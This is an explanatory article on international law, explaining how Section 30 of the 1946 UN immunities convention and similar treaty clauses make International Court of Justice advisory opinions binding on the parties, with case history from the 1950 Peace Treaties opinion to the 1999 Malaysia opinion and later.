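# Treaty clauses that make ICJ advisory opinions binding

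## What is an ICJ advisory opinion, and why does it not normally bind anyone?

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) has two functions. It decides lawsuits between states, and it advises UN bodies. An advisory opinion is the Court's answer to a legal question from an authorised UN organ or agency. Normally it binds nobody, not even the body that asked. The parties to a few treaties, however, agree in advance to accept an opinion as decisive or binding. The best-known clause to this effect is Section 30 of the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (the General Convention), which covers disputes between the UN and its member states.

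The International Court of Justice (ICJ) is the UN's principal judicial organ and sits at The Hague. Its founding treaty, the Statute, is part of the UN Charter, so every UN member is automatically a party to it. The General Assembly and the Security Council elect its fifteen judges to nine-year terms, and no two judges may have the same nationality. According to the Court's handbook (2019), which its Registry writes and which does not commit the judges, the Court began work in April 1946. It replaced the Permanent Court of International Justice, which the League of Nations had created and which had also decided disputes and given advisory opinions.

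### Lawsuits between states

International lawyers call a lawsuit between states a contentious case, and they call the Court's power to decide such cases its contentious jurisdiction. Under Article 34 of the Statute, only states can be parties to these cases, so a person, a company or an international organisation can neither sue nor be sued at the Court.

A state must also have consented to the Court's jurisdiction over the dispute. UN membership gives a state access to the Court but does not oblige it to appear as a defendant. Article 36 leaves several ways to consent. Two states can sign a special agreement that sends an existing dispute to the Court, and the Registry counted seventeen such cases up to the end of 2018. They may both have joined a treaty with a compromissory clause, which lets one party bring a dispute about that treaty to the Court without asking the other again. Or each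 may have filed a standing declaration that accepts the Court's jurisdiction over legal disputes with any state that has done the same. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the judges did not regard even a Security Council recommendation as a substitute for consent.

Defendants therefore have good reason to contest jurisdiction first. Germany did so in September 2026, in a case in which Nicaragua accuses it of facilitating genocide in Gaza through its support for Israel. Germany's representative told the judges they had no jurisdiction to rule on the claim, according to AFP's *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026). Under Article 36, the Court itself settles such objections.

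If the Court does have jurisdiction, its judgment is final and cannot be appealed. Under Article 59, it binds only the parties, and only in respect of that particular case. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, each member also undertakes to comply with the decision in any case to which it is a party. If a state does not comply, its opponent can turn to the Security Council, which may recommend or decide on measures to give effect to the judgment. The Council had never used that power by late 2024, according to HLS PILAC's *The Relationship between the SC and the ICJ* (2024), a primer from Harvard Law School. "Binding" here therefore means that a state that ignores a judgment breaks a legal obligation, though it may well go unpunished.

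### Advice to UN bodies

Article 96 of the Charter allows the General Assembly and the Security Council to ask the Court for an opinion on any legal question. Other UN organs and the specialised agencies can ask if the General Assembly has authorised them, but only about legal questions within the scope of their activities. States cannot ask. *Lawmaking Through Advisory Opinions*, an article in the *German Law Journal*, explains that this is because advisory opinions should not become a substitute for lawsuits. If states could ask, one state could bring its dispute with another before the Court without the other's consent.

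The International Court of Justice first decides whether it has jurisdiction by checking that the requesting body has authority to ask and that the question is a legal one. Some bodies may ask only about matters within their activities, so for them the Court checks this too. A political background does not disqualify a question. In *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, had asked whether its 1948 convention on freedom of association protects the right to strike. The Court found that the ILO could request opinions, that its Governing Body had the power to make this request, and that the question was legal and within the ILO's field. It then considered whether it should answer. Up to the end of 2018, the Court had found that it lacked jurisdiction over only one request, a World Health Organization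 question about the legality of using nuclear weapons in armed conflict.

The second stage exists because of one word. Article 65 of the Statute provides that the Court "may" give an opinion, and the judges read this as a discretion to decline even when they have jurisdiction. They have set the bar high, however: they will in principle answer unless there are "compelling reasons" not to. States have proposed many such reasons, among them that the opinion would have no legal effect, that it could endanger peace, that the facts were missing, or that the request mainly served the interests of one state. By the end of 2018 none had ever persuaded the Court to refuse. Owada (2011), in *Speech by H.E. Judge Hisashi Owada*, traced this willingness partly to the Court's position inside the UN, where the other principal organs can expect their judicial counterpart to help them with the law. (Hisashi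 Owada was President of the Court at the time but spoke in a personal capacity.)

The requesting body may follow the opinion or not. John Bassett Moore, a judge of the Permanent Court, was an early critic of this arrangement. In a passage reproduced in *Lawmaking Through Advisory Opinions*, he objected that a duty to give advice which the askers were "wholly at liberty to reject" would place a court below a tribunal of conciliation. The Court's discretion to decline requests answers part of that objection, since it means the Court has no absolute duty to advise. Whether the rest of the objection holds depends on how much weight a non-binding opinion carries.

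### Why the Court can advise without a state's consent

The advisory procedure appears to let a majority in the General Assembly bring a state's dispute before the International Court of Justice against that state's will. The leading answer to this objection is the Court's *Interpretation of Peace Treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania* (1950), usually called the *Peace Treaties* opinion.

The peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania after the Second World War obliged them to secure human rights, including freedom of expression and worship, to everyone under their jurisdiction. The United States, the United Kingdom and several allies accused them of violations, which they denied. Under the treaties, if negotiation failed, such disputes went to the Soviet, British and American heads of mission in the country concerned. If they could not resolve the dispute within two months,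 either side could demand a commission of three, whose decision would bind both. Each side was to name one member and the two were to agree on the third. If they did not agree within a month, either could ask the UN Secretary-General to choose. The three governments stopped the procedure by refusing to name their members. In October 1949 the General Assembly asked the Court whether there were disputes to which the procedure applied and, if so, whether the three governments had to appoint their members.

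None of the three belonged to the UN at the time, and all of them objected. They argued that no court can hold proceedings on a legal question pending between states without those states' consent. The International Court of Justice replied that this confused contentious cases with advisory ones. Consent is the basis of jurisdiction in a contentious case. An advisory opinion is only advice, and "as such, it has no binding force", even if it concerns a live dispute between states. The Court gives the opinion to the organ that requested it, not to the states, so that the organ can decide on its own course of action. No state, whether a UN member or not, can therefore prevent the UN from getting an opinion it wants. The underlying premise is that consent protects a state from obligations it has not accepted, and that advice creates no obligations.

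The judges still had to decide whether to use their discretion to refuse to answer. In 1923 the Permanent Court had declined to answer a question about Eastern Carelia, a territory disputed between Finland and Soviet Russia. Russia, which was outside the League, refused to take part. Answering would have amounted to deciding the dispute, and the answer depended on facts that the judges could not establish without hearing both sides. In 1950 the Court thought the position was very different, because the General Assembly had asked only whether the commission procedure applied, and the judges could answer without considering whether anyone had violated human rights. They answered yes to both questions, by eleven votes to three. The dissenters thought that the Court should have declined.

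So consent still matters in advisory proceedings, but it affects the Court's discretion to answer, not its jurisdiction. In the *Western Sahara* opinion of 1975, as Owada recounted, the Court accepted that the lack of an interested state's consent could make an answer incompatible with its role as a court. It answered without Spain's consent because the controversy had arisen in the General Assembly's own proceedings and not separately between two states. It reasoned similarly in 2004 about Israel's construction of a wall in occupied Palestinian territory, which it considered a direct concern of the UN. This test does not look hard to pass, because a request comes from a body that is already dealing with the subject, so the subject will nearly always have some connection to the UN's work.

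The Court told the General Assembly that the three governments were obliged to appoint members to the commissions, but they still appointed nobody. This led to a second opinion, of 18 July 1950 (reproduced by WorldCourts). The General Assembly had also asked whether the Secretary-General could name the third member when one side refused to name its own. The Court answered no, and the commissions were never formed.

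In 1950 the Court held that it did not need states' consent to give an advisory opinion, because the opinion would not bind them. That reasoning does not fully apply when a treaty, such as the General Convention, makes the opinion binding, so the consent has to come from the treaty.

### Binding force, authority and the underlying law

An advisory opinion that is not binding can still have legal weight, and the rules in it can still be binding.

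An advisory opinion is binding if disregarding it is itself a breach of an obligation, which ordinarily it is not. Owada noted that Article 59 of the Statute, on the binding force of decisions, refers to contentious cases and not to opinions. The Charter's procedure for non-compliance, in Article 94, does not cover opinions either, since it deals with decisions and judgments in cases that have parties.

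Advisory opinions differ little from judgments in their authority, meaning the weight that governments, courts and lawyers give to the Court's account of the law. In both, the same judges apply the same sources of law after similar deliberations. The Court's handbook claims only that once the Court has ruled on a point in an opinion, a contrary argument becomes harder to justify. Brown (2025), a judge of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, went further in a lecture at Lincoln's Inn, arguing that pronouncements in opinions carry no less weight than those in judgments and so limit states' freedom to assess the legality of their own conduct. People who work at international courts might be expected to think highly of what those courts produce, but governments often speak in much the same way.

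If the rules an opinion describes come from a treaty in force or from customary law, they bind the states subject to them, whatever the status of the opinion. According to a Swiss government fact sheet, an opinion does not directly bind states, but the international law it interprets does.

The Court's unanimous opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025 shows how an advisory opinion can clarify states' legal obligations without itself being binding. IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change* explains that the judges found that countries have a duty to protect the climate system from greenhouse gas emissions and may be legally responsible if they fail. No state has to obey the opinion itself, but states' existing climate obligations still apply, and there is now an authoritative reading of them. In May 2026 the General Assembly adopted a follow-up resolution by 141 votes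 to 8, with 28 abstentions, according to UN News' *General Assembly backs historic World Court climate crisis ruling* (2026). The resolution (UN, 2026) welcomed the opinion as an "authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law" and called on states to comply with "their respective obligations" under that law, rather than with the opinion. The Jordan Times' *UN members reinforce nations' climate change obligations* reports that negotiations significantly altered the original draft, which Vanuatu had written to put the opinion into practice, and that the United States, Russia and Iran were among those that voted against the resolution.

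The strike opinion works the same way on a narrower subject. Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law* describes eleven years of failed discussions inside the ILO before the request. UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026) reports that the judges then held, by ten votes to four, that the 1948 convention protects the right to strike. States that have ratified the convention must respect it, and they will now find it difficult to argue that it does not cover strikes. The opinion does not create a treaty obligation for states that never ratified it. The four dissenting votes probably also give a reluctant government more grounds for argument than the unanimous climate opinion does.

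### Organisations that cannot go to court

Neither of the Court's two functions is well suited to a dispute between a state and an international organisation. In its 1949 *Reparation for Injuries* opinion, the Court concluded that the UN is a legal person in international law and can bring an international claim against a state over harm to one of its agents. But the UN cannot bring that claim before the Court, and no state can sue the UN there, because Article 34 allows only states to be parties. According to the Court's handbook, proposals to let organisations be parties have failed. An organisation can supply information in a case between states, for instance when the meaning of its own constitution is in question, but it does not become a party by doing so.

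Suppose a government puts a UN official on trial and the UN maintains that the official is immune. The Court cannot give a binding judgment in a dispute with the UN, but the General Assembly can ask it for an advisory opinion on the immunity, whether or not the government agrees. The government can then reject the opinion and continue the trial, because the opinion does not bind it. The drafters of the General Convention addressed this problem in 1946 by keeping the advisory procedure and adding, in Section 30, a promise by both sides to accept the opinion as decisive.

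## How can a treaty make an advisory opinion binding?

A treaty can make an advisory opinion binding because its parties promise one another to follow it. Neither the UN Charter nor the Court's Statute gives an opinion binding force. The General Convention leaves both unchanged but adds an agreement that when the UN and a member disagree about what the Convention requires, they will put the legal question to the Court and accept the answer. A government that disregards the opinion breaks the Convention, although under the Statute the opinion is still only advice.

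The General Assembly approved the Convention on 13 February 1946 and proposed it to every member, according to its preamble (United Nations, 1946). The Convention carries out Article 105 of the Charter, which grants the UN, its officials and members' representatives the immunities they need for their work. By 1998, 137 members had joined.

### The text of Section 30

The first of Section 30's three sentences sends all differences over the interpretation or application of the Convention to the Court, unless the parties agree to settle a particular difference another way. Between two states, this is a compromissory clause. If one state arrests another's delegate on the way to a UN meeting, and they disagree about whether the Convention protects the delegate, either can bring an ordinary lawsuit, and the Court then gives a judgment.

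Under the next sentence, if a difference arises between the UN and a member, "a request shall be made" for an advisory opinion, in accordance with Article 96 of the Charter and Article 65 of the Statute. The sentence does not name who must make the request, but because it refers to Article 96, only a UN organ with authority to ask for opinions can do so. Neither the government nor the Secretary-General, who normally argues the UN's side, has that authority, so each must persuade an organ that does to make the request.

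Under Section 30, the request may cover "any legal question involved", which is narrower than the whole dispute. The Court answers the questions in the request rather than deciding the parties' claims as it would in a lawsuit, and the parties must work out anything those questions leave open.

The last sentence of Section 30 contains the promise that the opinion "shall be accepted as decisive by the parties". Without that promise, the section would add little to Article 96.

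### Why the drafters needed two routes

Governments had settled the Court's Statute at San Francisco in 1945, so the drafters of the General Convention had to work within it. Article 34 of the Statute allows only states to be parties in cases before the Court. If Section 30 had sent every difference to the Court as a lawsuit, it would have failed in disputes between the UN and a government, which a treaty on UN immunities was likely to produce.

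Reinisch (2024) wrote *Second report on the settlement of disputes* for the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that helps codify international law. He traced Article 34 to the Statute of the Permanent Court and to an early twentieth-century view that only states have rights and duties under international law. Changing Article 34 would have required the same procedure as amending the Charter, including ratification by all five permanent members of the Security Council. The UN could already use the advisory procedure, which lacked only a duty to follow the result.

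The International Court of Justice explained a similar clause this way in *Judgments of the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organisation* (1956), in which UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, challenged rulings in favour of four of its employees. The tribunal's statute made the Court's opinion on such a challenge binding. The Court noted that Article 34 of its own Statute ruled out a lawsuit between an organisation and its staff, and that under this clause "advisory proceedings take the place of contentious proceedings".

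### Where the binding force comes from

In 1956 the International Court of Justice acknowledged that a binding effect went beyond what the Charter or the Statute gives an advisory opinion. But it described the clause as "nothing but a rule of conduct" for UNESCO's Executive Board, which had requested the opinion. The clause governed what the Board did with the opinion. It did not affect the Court's procedure, the judges' reasoning or their answer, so it was no reason for the Court to refuse the request.

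The International Court of Justice applied this reasoning to Section 30 in *Difference Relating to Immunity from Legal Process of a Special Rapporteur* (1999), which concerned a disagreement between the UN and Malaysia over a UN expert's immunity from defamation suits. The request for this opinion was the first to refer to Section 30. In paragraph 25 the judges distinguished the advisory nature of their task from the effects that the parties to a dispute may choose to give an opinion "in their mutual relations". Those effects lie outside the Charter and the Statute and come from "separate agreements", in this case Section 30. Both the UN and Malaysia had expressly acknowledged that the opinion would be decisive.

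The judges also repeated the statement from the 1950 *Peace Treaties* opinion that an advisory opinion "as such" has no binding force. "As such" means that an opinion does not bind anyone merely because the Court has given it. States can still agree by treaty to be bound by it.

In a dispute under Section 30, the mechanism therefore works as follows:

1. A state joins the General Convention without excluding Section 30, and so promises in advance to accept the Court's opinion in any difference with the UN.
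2. A difference arises, and an authorised UN organ puts a legal question about it to the Court.
3. The Court takes its power to answer from the Charter and the Statute, not from the Convention. It checks its jurisdiction and considers whether there are compelling reasons to decline, as it does with any request.
4. The Court gives an advisory opinion in the usual way.
5. Section 30 obliges the UN and the state to accept that opinion.

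The third step creates a weakness because the parties' agreement does not bind the Court, which keeps its discretion to decline the request. If it declined, there would be no opinion to accept, and Section 30 provides no substitute. A 1986 convention on treaties made by international organisations does provide one. According to Reinisch, certain disputes under that convention go to arbitration if the Court does not grant the request for an opinion.

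### Precedents at the Permanent Court

The idea of agreeing in advance to act on an opinion is older than the General Convention. Article 14 of the Covenant of the League of Nations allowed the League's Council and Assembly to ask the Permanent Court about "any dispute or question", including ongoing disputes between governments. Priess (2026) reports in *The Settlement of Inter-State Disputes through ICJ Advisory Opinions* that some lawyers objected to this power because they expected governments to ignore the opinions and so damage the Court's reputation. Others objected because they thought the opinions would carry so much authority that states would in practice lose their right to stay out of court.

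The United States Senate took the latter view. In 1926 it agreed to American membership of the Permanent Court, but only if the Court would not consider, without American consent, any request that touched a dispute in which the United States had or claimed an interest. Hudson, an American international lawyer whom Priess quotes, pointed out that the United States could have stopped the Court merely by claiming an interest. The other states did not accept the condition, and the United States never ratified the Statute.

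The judges of the Permanent Court made the advisory procedure resemble a lawsuit. Their rules of 1922 required the full Court to deliberate on each opinion and the Registrar to notify the League's members of each request. The judges also rejected a proposal to allow confidential requests. In 1927 a committee of three judges concluded that, where a request involved contending parties, the difference between advisory and contentious cases was "only nominal". The committee called the view that opinions did not bind "more theoretical than real". *Separate Opinion by Judge Azevedo*, from the *Peace Treaties* proceedings, quotes this passage. John Bassett Moore, a member of the committee, had earlier complained that governments were free to reject the Court's advice.

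Authority of this kind still fell short of a legal duty, which states could create only by agreement. In 1922 Britain and France disagreed about French nationality decrees in Tunis and Morocco that affected British subjects. They arranged for the League's Council to ask the Permanent Court whether the matter fell solely within France's domestic jurisdiction. They agreed in advance that if the Court said it did not, the whole dispute would go to arbitration or judicial settlement. This promise was more limited than the one in Section 30 because it covered only the next step in the dispute, not its outcome.

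Some clauses also made the Permanent Court's opinions binding in themselves. The French scholar Guillaume Bacot examined these clauses, and those that apply to the present Court, in a 1980 article. Ago (1991) drew on Bacot's work in his own analysis of such clauses, *"Binding" Advisory Opinions of the International Court of Justice*.

### Can a court give binding advice?

The recipient of advice may normally reject it, so "binding advice" sounds like a contradiction. Córdova (1956) supported a version of this objection in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Córdova*. He was convinced that the Court was not competent to give an opinion in circumstances such as UNESCO's and should have refused.

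The majority answered that the Court's function is separate from the effect of its opinion. A valuer writes the same report whether a buyer and seller only want to know what a house is worth or have signed a contract to trade at the valuer's price. If they have signed, the contract creates the duty to pay that price. Section 30 makes the opinion binding in the same way, and the Court does what it does in any other advisory case.

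I think this answers the objection about binding force, but it does not mean the Court must accept every arrangement a treaty creates.

In the same 1956 opinion, the International Court of Justice then considered whether the procedure was compatible with its judicial character, particularly whether both sides had equal rights. A clause that gave one side an unfair advantage could still fail that test.

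The judges declined to discuss whether the arrangement was wise or the reasons for adopting it. Bacot saw this as a refusal to take a position on questions the Court should have resolved. Ago thought Bacot had read too much into the remark.

### Does the clause evade consent?

The Court's 1950 reasoning on consent does not cover binding opinions. For these, the argument is that states consent through the clause itself, since Section 30 applies to a state only because it joined the Convention. Compromissory clauses likewise commit states before anyone knows what the dispute will be.

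Some governments saw in 1946 that this was a serious commitment. *Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations*, a report by the UN General Assembly's Sixth Committee, records that this legal committee approved the draft unanimously. But the Soviet, Ukrainian and Byelorussian delegations reserved their position on Section 30 because they thought it raised constitutional problems that representative bodies at home would have to consider. Argentina's delegate warned that his government might do the same. A state that objects to the clause can join the Convention with a reservation, a declaration that it does not accept a particular provision.

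Ordinary advisory opinions arguably raise a harder problem of consent than binding ones. If the 1927 committee was right that their lack of binding force is largely theoretical, an opinion on a dispute puts real pressure on a state that never agreed to the procedure. A binding opinion under Section 30 puts more pressure on a state, but that state has agreed to the procedure.

A narrower worry is that the UN is one side in the difference, and a UN organ writes the question that the Court will answer. In 1998 the Secretary-General proposed two questions about the Malaysian dispute, but the Economic and Social Council, one of the UN's principal organs, adopted a different text after informal consultations. Malaysia's observer criticised parts of the Secretary-General's account but did not comment on the new wording. The state had agreed in advance to accept the answer, but it had no vote on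 the question unless it sat on the Council.

### What if the requesting body is not the party bound?

In 1956 the Court described a binding clause as a rule of conduct for the body that requests the opinion. That description fits the UNESCO case, where the Executive Board both requested the opinion and had to follow it. It does not fit Section 30 very well, because the Economic and Social Council may request the opinion, but the UN as a whole and a member state must accept it.

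The International Court of Justice's 1999 formulation fits it better. The Court said that the opinion is binding between the parties to the dispute because they agreed that it would be. It therefore does not matter who receives the opinion. Two companies can agree to follow a ruling that a regulator gives to a third company, and they owe that duty to each other, not to the regulator. Likewise, a member state owes its duty under Section 30 to the UN, the other party to the agreement, and the Council's role is to bring the question to the Court.

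### What "decisive" requires

*Les effets juridiques et politiques de l'avis*, a French account of the legal and political effects of opinions, uses the Charter's principle of good faith to argue that a body requesting an ordinary opinion has a duty to take it seriously. The account adds that the body remains free, within limits, to decide what to do next. Section 30 removes that freedom by requiring the parties to treat the Court's answer as settling the legal question and to act accordingly. Some clauses use "binding" instead of "decisive", but in 1999 the Court treated the two as equivalent.

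The duty applies to both sides. If the Court had found that the expert in the Malaysian dispute had no immunity, the UN would have had to stop claiming it. This does not conflict with the understanding reached at San Francisco, which the French account also describes, that no principal organ of the UN, including the Court, could impose a binding interpretation of the Charter on another. Section 30 concerns the General Convention rather than the Charter, and the General Assembly itself approved the clause.

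How much an opinion settles depends on what the request asks. In 1998 the Council asked both whether the Convention's provision on experts applied and what Malaysia's legal obligations were, so the Court could tell the Malaysian government to pass the opinion on to its courts. If the Council had asked only about the expert's immunity, the UN and Malaysia could have gone on arguing about what the government had to do. International law places the duty to comply on the state, but each country's own law determines whether its judges must follow the opinion directly.

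Other members of the Convention have no duty to accept an opinion about a difference to which they are not a party. Section 30 refers to "the parties", and in 1999 the Court referred to the parties to an existing dispute. Article 59 of the Statute places a similar limit on judgments. In practice, another government with a similar dispute could expect the Court to give the same answer.

It is less clear whether the opinion settles the matter permanently. A judgment is *res judicata*, so the parties cannot litigate the same matter again. Ago noted that two leading writers, Shabtai Rosenne and Paolo Benvenuti, disagreed on whether a binding opinion is also *res judicata*. Benvenuti also thought that a binding opinion deprives the organisation of other powers in the same case, such as the power to mediate.

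The Court's 1999 reasoning suggests a weaker kind of finality than *res judicata*. If the binding force comes from an agreement, neither party can reopen the question alone without breaking that agreement, but the two can still agree on something else. The agreement also would not prevent the Court from reconsidering the point if an authorised body asked about it again. But for a government that dislikes the answer, the practical difference is small.

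### What happens if a state ignores the opinion?

A state that ignores a decisive opinion breaches Section 30, usually in addition to the immunities provision at issue. The UN can make an international claim against it, but Article 34 still prevents the UN from suing at the ICJ. The UN could request another decisive opinion, on the consequences of the breach, but the state might ignore that one too.

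For judgments, Article 94(2) of the Charter also allows recourse to the Security Council. The argument for extending this to opinions under Section 30 is that such an opinion replaces a judgment the Court could not give, and that the parties have accepted it as decisive.

Article 94(2) of the Charter probably does not apply to these opinions. It provides a remedy when a party to a case does not comply with a judgment, but an advisory opinion is not a judgment, and under Article 34 of the Court's Statute the UN cannot be a party to a case. The Court has also said that the binding effect comes from outside the Charter, and it would be odd if an obligation under a separate agreement carried a Charter remedy. The Security Council could still discuss the matter under its general powers, but a dispute over one official's immunity would rarely justify strong measures.

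Article 94(2) does apply when two states litigate under the first sentence of Section 30, because that procedure ends in a judgment. In principle, another party to the Convention might sue a state over the conduct that led to the state's difference with the UN. The suing party would first have to show that it had its own dispute with that state and a legal interest in the outcome.

The loss of Article 94(2) matters less than it may appear, because the provision has had little practical use even for judgments. States have other reasons to comply, such as their reputation and continuing relations with the UN. In the Malaysian dispute, compliance came slowly. The Court gave its opinion in April 1999, and according to Reinisch, the claimants withdrew the last lawsuit in 2001.

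### Ago's alternative: let the UN go to court

In a 1991 article, Roberto Ago, a judge of the Court, observed that an opinion of December 1989 on the immunity of another UN expert had revived interest in the "dual application" of the advisory procedure. UN bodies use the procedure to obtain legal guidance, and under binding-opinion clauses it also settles disputes with an organisation that cannot sue. Ago had already set out his views on the subject in a separate opinion in a 1987 staff case.

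His article invited responses. One correspondent, whose letter the *American Journal of International Law* printed in 1992 directly after the obituary *Georg Schwarzenberger (1908-1991)*, found his argument highly persuasive and took it to favour letting the UN appear before the Court as a party to contentious cases. The UN would then obtain a judgment in its own name, so advisory opinions would not need to be binding. But this change would require amending the Statute.

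The letter also listed practical questions that the UN would have to answer. The writer thought the General Assembly would most likely decide when to sue, partly because litigation costs money. States would have to consent, either case by case or in advance, perhaps through an amendment to the General Convention. Strategy must be kept confidential, which is impossible in an open Assembly debate, so the writer suggested that a small committee advise the Secretary-General. The Assembly could not then reopen the committee's decisions. The UN might also have to commit itself formally to obey judgments, because Article 94(1) places that duty on UN members, not on the UN itself.

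Binding-opinion clauses avoid most of these problems because they do not change the Statute. In a May 2024 debate, Fathalla, a member of the International Law Commission, saw binding opinions as one way to expand the Court's role in disputes involving organisations without amending the Statute, according to the Commission's *Provisional summary record of the 3660th meeting* (2024). However, he also wanted the Commission to explore contentious jurisdiction. Another member, Oral, doubted that there was much unmet demand. She thought the evidence showed that states and organisations preferred negotiation and had not complained about a lack of access to courts.

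The small number of disputes gives Oral's view some support. Oyarzabal (2026), also a member of the Commission, described disputes between states and organisations as relatively rare, and Reinisch counted only one opinion given under a treaty clause of this kind. With so few cases, governments have little reason to pursue a Charter-style amendment for the UN's benefit. A clause in a new treaty needs only the agreement of the states that join it and a body with authority to ask the Court for an opinion.

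## Which treaties contain such clauses?

Most binding-opinion clauses are in treaties on the immunities of international organisations, and these follow Section 30 closely. Two treaties from the 1980s have similar clauses for other kinds of dispute, and the ILO's constitution has an older and vaguer version. Reinisch surveyed most of these clauses in his 2024 report to the International Law Commission (ILC). Some headquarters agreements between an organisation and its host state also contain binding-opinion clauses.

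| Treaty | Disputes covered | Who can start the request | Words on effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Convention (1946), Section 30 | Differences between the UN and a member over the convention | An authorised UN organ | "accepted as decisive by the parties" |
| Specialized Agencies Convention (1947), Section 32 | Differences between an agency and a member over the convention | The agency, if it has authority to ask, or a UN organ | "accepted as decisive by the parties" |
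| IAEA privileges agreement (1959), Section 34 | Differences between the IAEA and a member over the agreement | The IAEA or a UN organ | "accepted as decisive by the parties" |
| Vienna Convention on treaties of international organisations (1986), Article 66(2) | Disputes involving an organisation over whether a treaty conflicts with a peremptory norm | Any party to the dispute, in some cases only through a UN member and a UN organ | "accepted as decisive by all the parties to the dispute" |
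| UN drug trafficking convention (1988), Article 32(3) | Disputes over the convention that involve a regional economic integration organisation | The regional organisation, through a UN member and the Economic and Social Council | "regarded as decisive" |
| ILO Constitution, Article 37(1) | Questions or disputes over the meaning of the Constitution or of an ILO convention | The International Labour Conference or the Governing Body | "referred for decision" |

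### The specialised agencies and the IAEA

The General Convention covers the UN but not its specialised agencies, such as UNESCO and the World Health Organization, which are separate organisations with their own members and budgets. In November 1947 the General Assembly approved a second treaty for them, the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the Specialized Agencies. Each state that joins this convention names the agencies to which it will apply it.

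Section 32 repeats Section 30 almost word for word, with the agency in place of the UN. It adds that a request must comply with the agreement between the UN and the agency concerned. These agreements authorize the agencies to request advisory opinions, within limits. For example, the ILO may not ask about its relations with the UN or other agencies, as the International Court of Justice noted in the right-to-strike case. This limit would not prevent it from asking about a dispute with a member state.

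Unlike the Secretary-General under Section 30, most agencies can make their own request, so under Section 32 the agency is both a party to the difference and the body that puts the question to the Court. A government on the other side cannot make a request. The words "a request shall be made" suggest that the agency must make one, but if it did not, the government would need a majority in the General Assembly or another authorised organ. The Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail, would have the same difficulty because, although it is a specialised agency, it does not appear in the list of authorised bodies that Reinisch took from the Court's website.

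Under the 1947 convention, a decisive opinion can also release a government from an obligation. Under Section 24, a state that believes an agency has abused an immunity must first consult the agency. If consultation fails, the question goes to the Court under Section 32. If the Court finds an abuse, the state may withhold that immunity from the agency.

Nobody has yet obtained an opinion under Section 32. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization drafted questions for the Court during a long dispute with Italy over the organization's immunity from Italian courts, but according to Reinisch, diplomacy made the request unnecessary.

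The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is not a specialised agency, so it has its own 1959 privileges agreement. Its Section 34 follows the same pattern, and the IAEA has authority to request opinions itself.

### The 1986 Vienna Convention

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out how states make, interpret and end treaties with one another. A second Vienna Convention, of 1986, applies largely the same rules to treaties that international organisations conclude with states or among themselves. Article 66 of the 1986 convention has the most elaborate binding-opinion clause of any treaty in this section, but it covers only a narrow class of disputes.

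The clause concerns peremptory norms, also called *jus cogens*. These are rules of international law, such as the prohibition of genocide, that no treaty can set aside. Under Article 53, a treaty is void if it conflicts with such a norm when the parties conclude it. Under Article 64, an existing treaty becomes void if a new peremptory norm emerges that conflicts with it. A party could abuse these rules to escape an inconvenient treaty, so the drafters wanted an independent body to decide whether the conflict was real. The 1969 convention gives that role to the International Court of Justice, which decides the question in an ordinary lawsuit. International organisations cannot be parties to such lawsuits, so the 1986 convention needed a different procedure.

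Suppose a state claims that its treaty with an organisation is void on this ground, and the organisation objects. They have twelve months from the objection to find a solution. After that, the route depends on who wants the opinion:

- **A state** can ask the General Assembly or the Security Council to request an opinion. If the state is not a UN member, it acts through one that is. If the organisation on the other side has authority to approach the Court, the state can instead ask that organisation's competent organ to make the request.
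- **The UN, or an organisation with authority under Article 96 of the Charter,** can make the request itself.
- **Any other organisation** must find a UN member willing to take the matter to the General Assembly or the Security Council.

All parties to the dispute must accept the opinion as decisive, whoever starts the procedure. A dispute purely between states still goes to the Court as a lawsuit. The parties can agree to arbitration instead.

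Under this arrangement, the party that wants an opinion relies on another body to request it. A regional organisation with no link to the UN can therefore obtain an opinion that binds its opponent, although neither the Charter nor the Statute gives it access to the Court. But this depends on politics, because the organisation has to find a sponsor, and the sponsor has to win a vote. Reinisch pointed out that a simple majority is enough in the General Assembly, because the Assembly does not treat requests for opinions as "important questions" that need a two-thirds majority. In the Security Council, a permanent member might veto the request.

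If "the request" for an opinion is not granted, any party can take the dispute to arbitration by notifying the others in writing. This wording seems to cover a refusal by the General Assembly as well as one by the Court, since a state must first make a request to the Assembly. It is less clear what happens if the Assembly leaves the item on its agenda for years without deciding, since Article 66 sets no deadline for the vote.

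The fallback to arbitration comes from the ILC's final draft of 1982, which sent disputes about peremptory norms to arbitration when an organisation was involved. Arbitration had the advantage of being open to every organisation without anyone's permission. At the 1986 Vienna conference, governments made the Court's advisory procedure the first option and kept arbitration as the fallback. This brought the text closer to the 1969 convention, so that the same court could decide what counts as a peremptory norm under both.

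Nobody can use the procedure yet because the convention needs ratification by thirty-five states, and ratifications by organisations do not count towards that number. Reinisch reported in March 2024, thirty-eight years after the convention's adoption, that it was still not in force. Governments accepted decisive opinions only for a small category of dispute. For all other disputes over the invalidity, termination or suspension of a treaty, Article 66 provides only for conciliation, in which a commission proposes a settlement that the parties may reject.

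### The 1988 drug trafficking convention

The UN Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances adopted the same idea two years later and has been in force since 1990. Regional economic integration organisations can join it, which in practice means the European Union. If two states have a dispute about the convention that they cannot settle by other means, either can bring a case before the Court. If the European Union is a party to the dispute, Article 32(3) allows it, through a UN member, to ask the Economic and Social Council to request an advisory opinion, which is then decisive. The Council is a natural choice because it already supervises the UN's work on drug control, so the question would fall within its activities.

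Article 32(3) is much shorter than Article 66 and leaves more gaps. Only the regional organisation can start the procedure. If a South American government believed that the European Union had broken the convention, it could neither sue nor invoke Article 32(3). It might persuade the Economic and Social Council to ask the Court for an opinion, but the European Union could then argue that the opinion was not binding because the request had not come through the treaty's procedure. The convention does not provide for arbitration if the Council declines to ask. States and regional organisations can also exclude the procedure by declaration when they join.

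### "For decision" in the ILO Constitution

Article 37 of the ILO Constitution goes back to 1919, when the ILO's founding rules were part of the Treaty of Versailles. It is much broader than the clauses on immunities. "Any question or dispute" about the meaning of the Constitution, or of any convention that ILO members conclude under it, "shall be referred for decision" to the Court, even if there is no disagreement between the organisation and a member.

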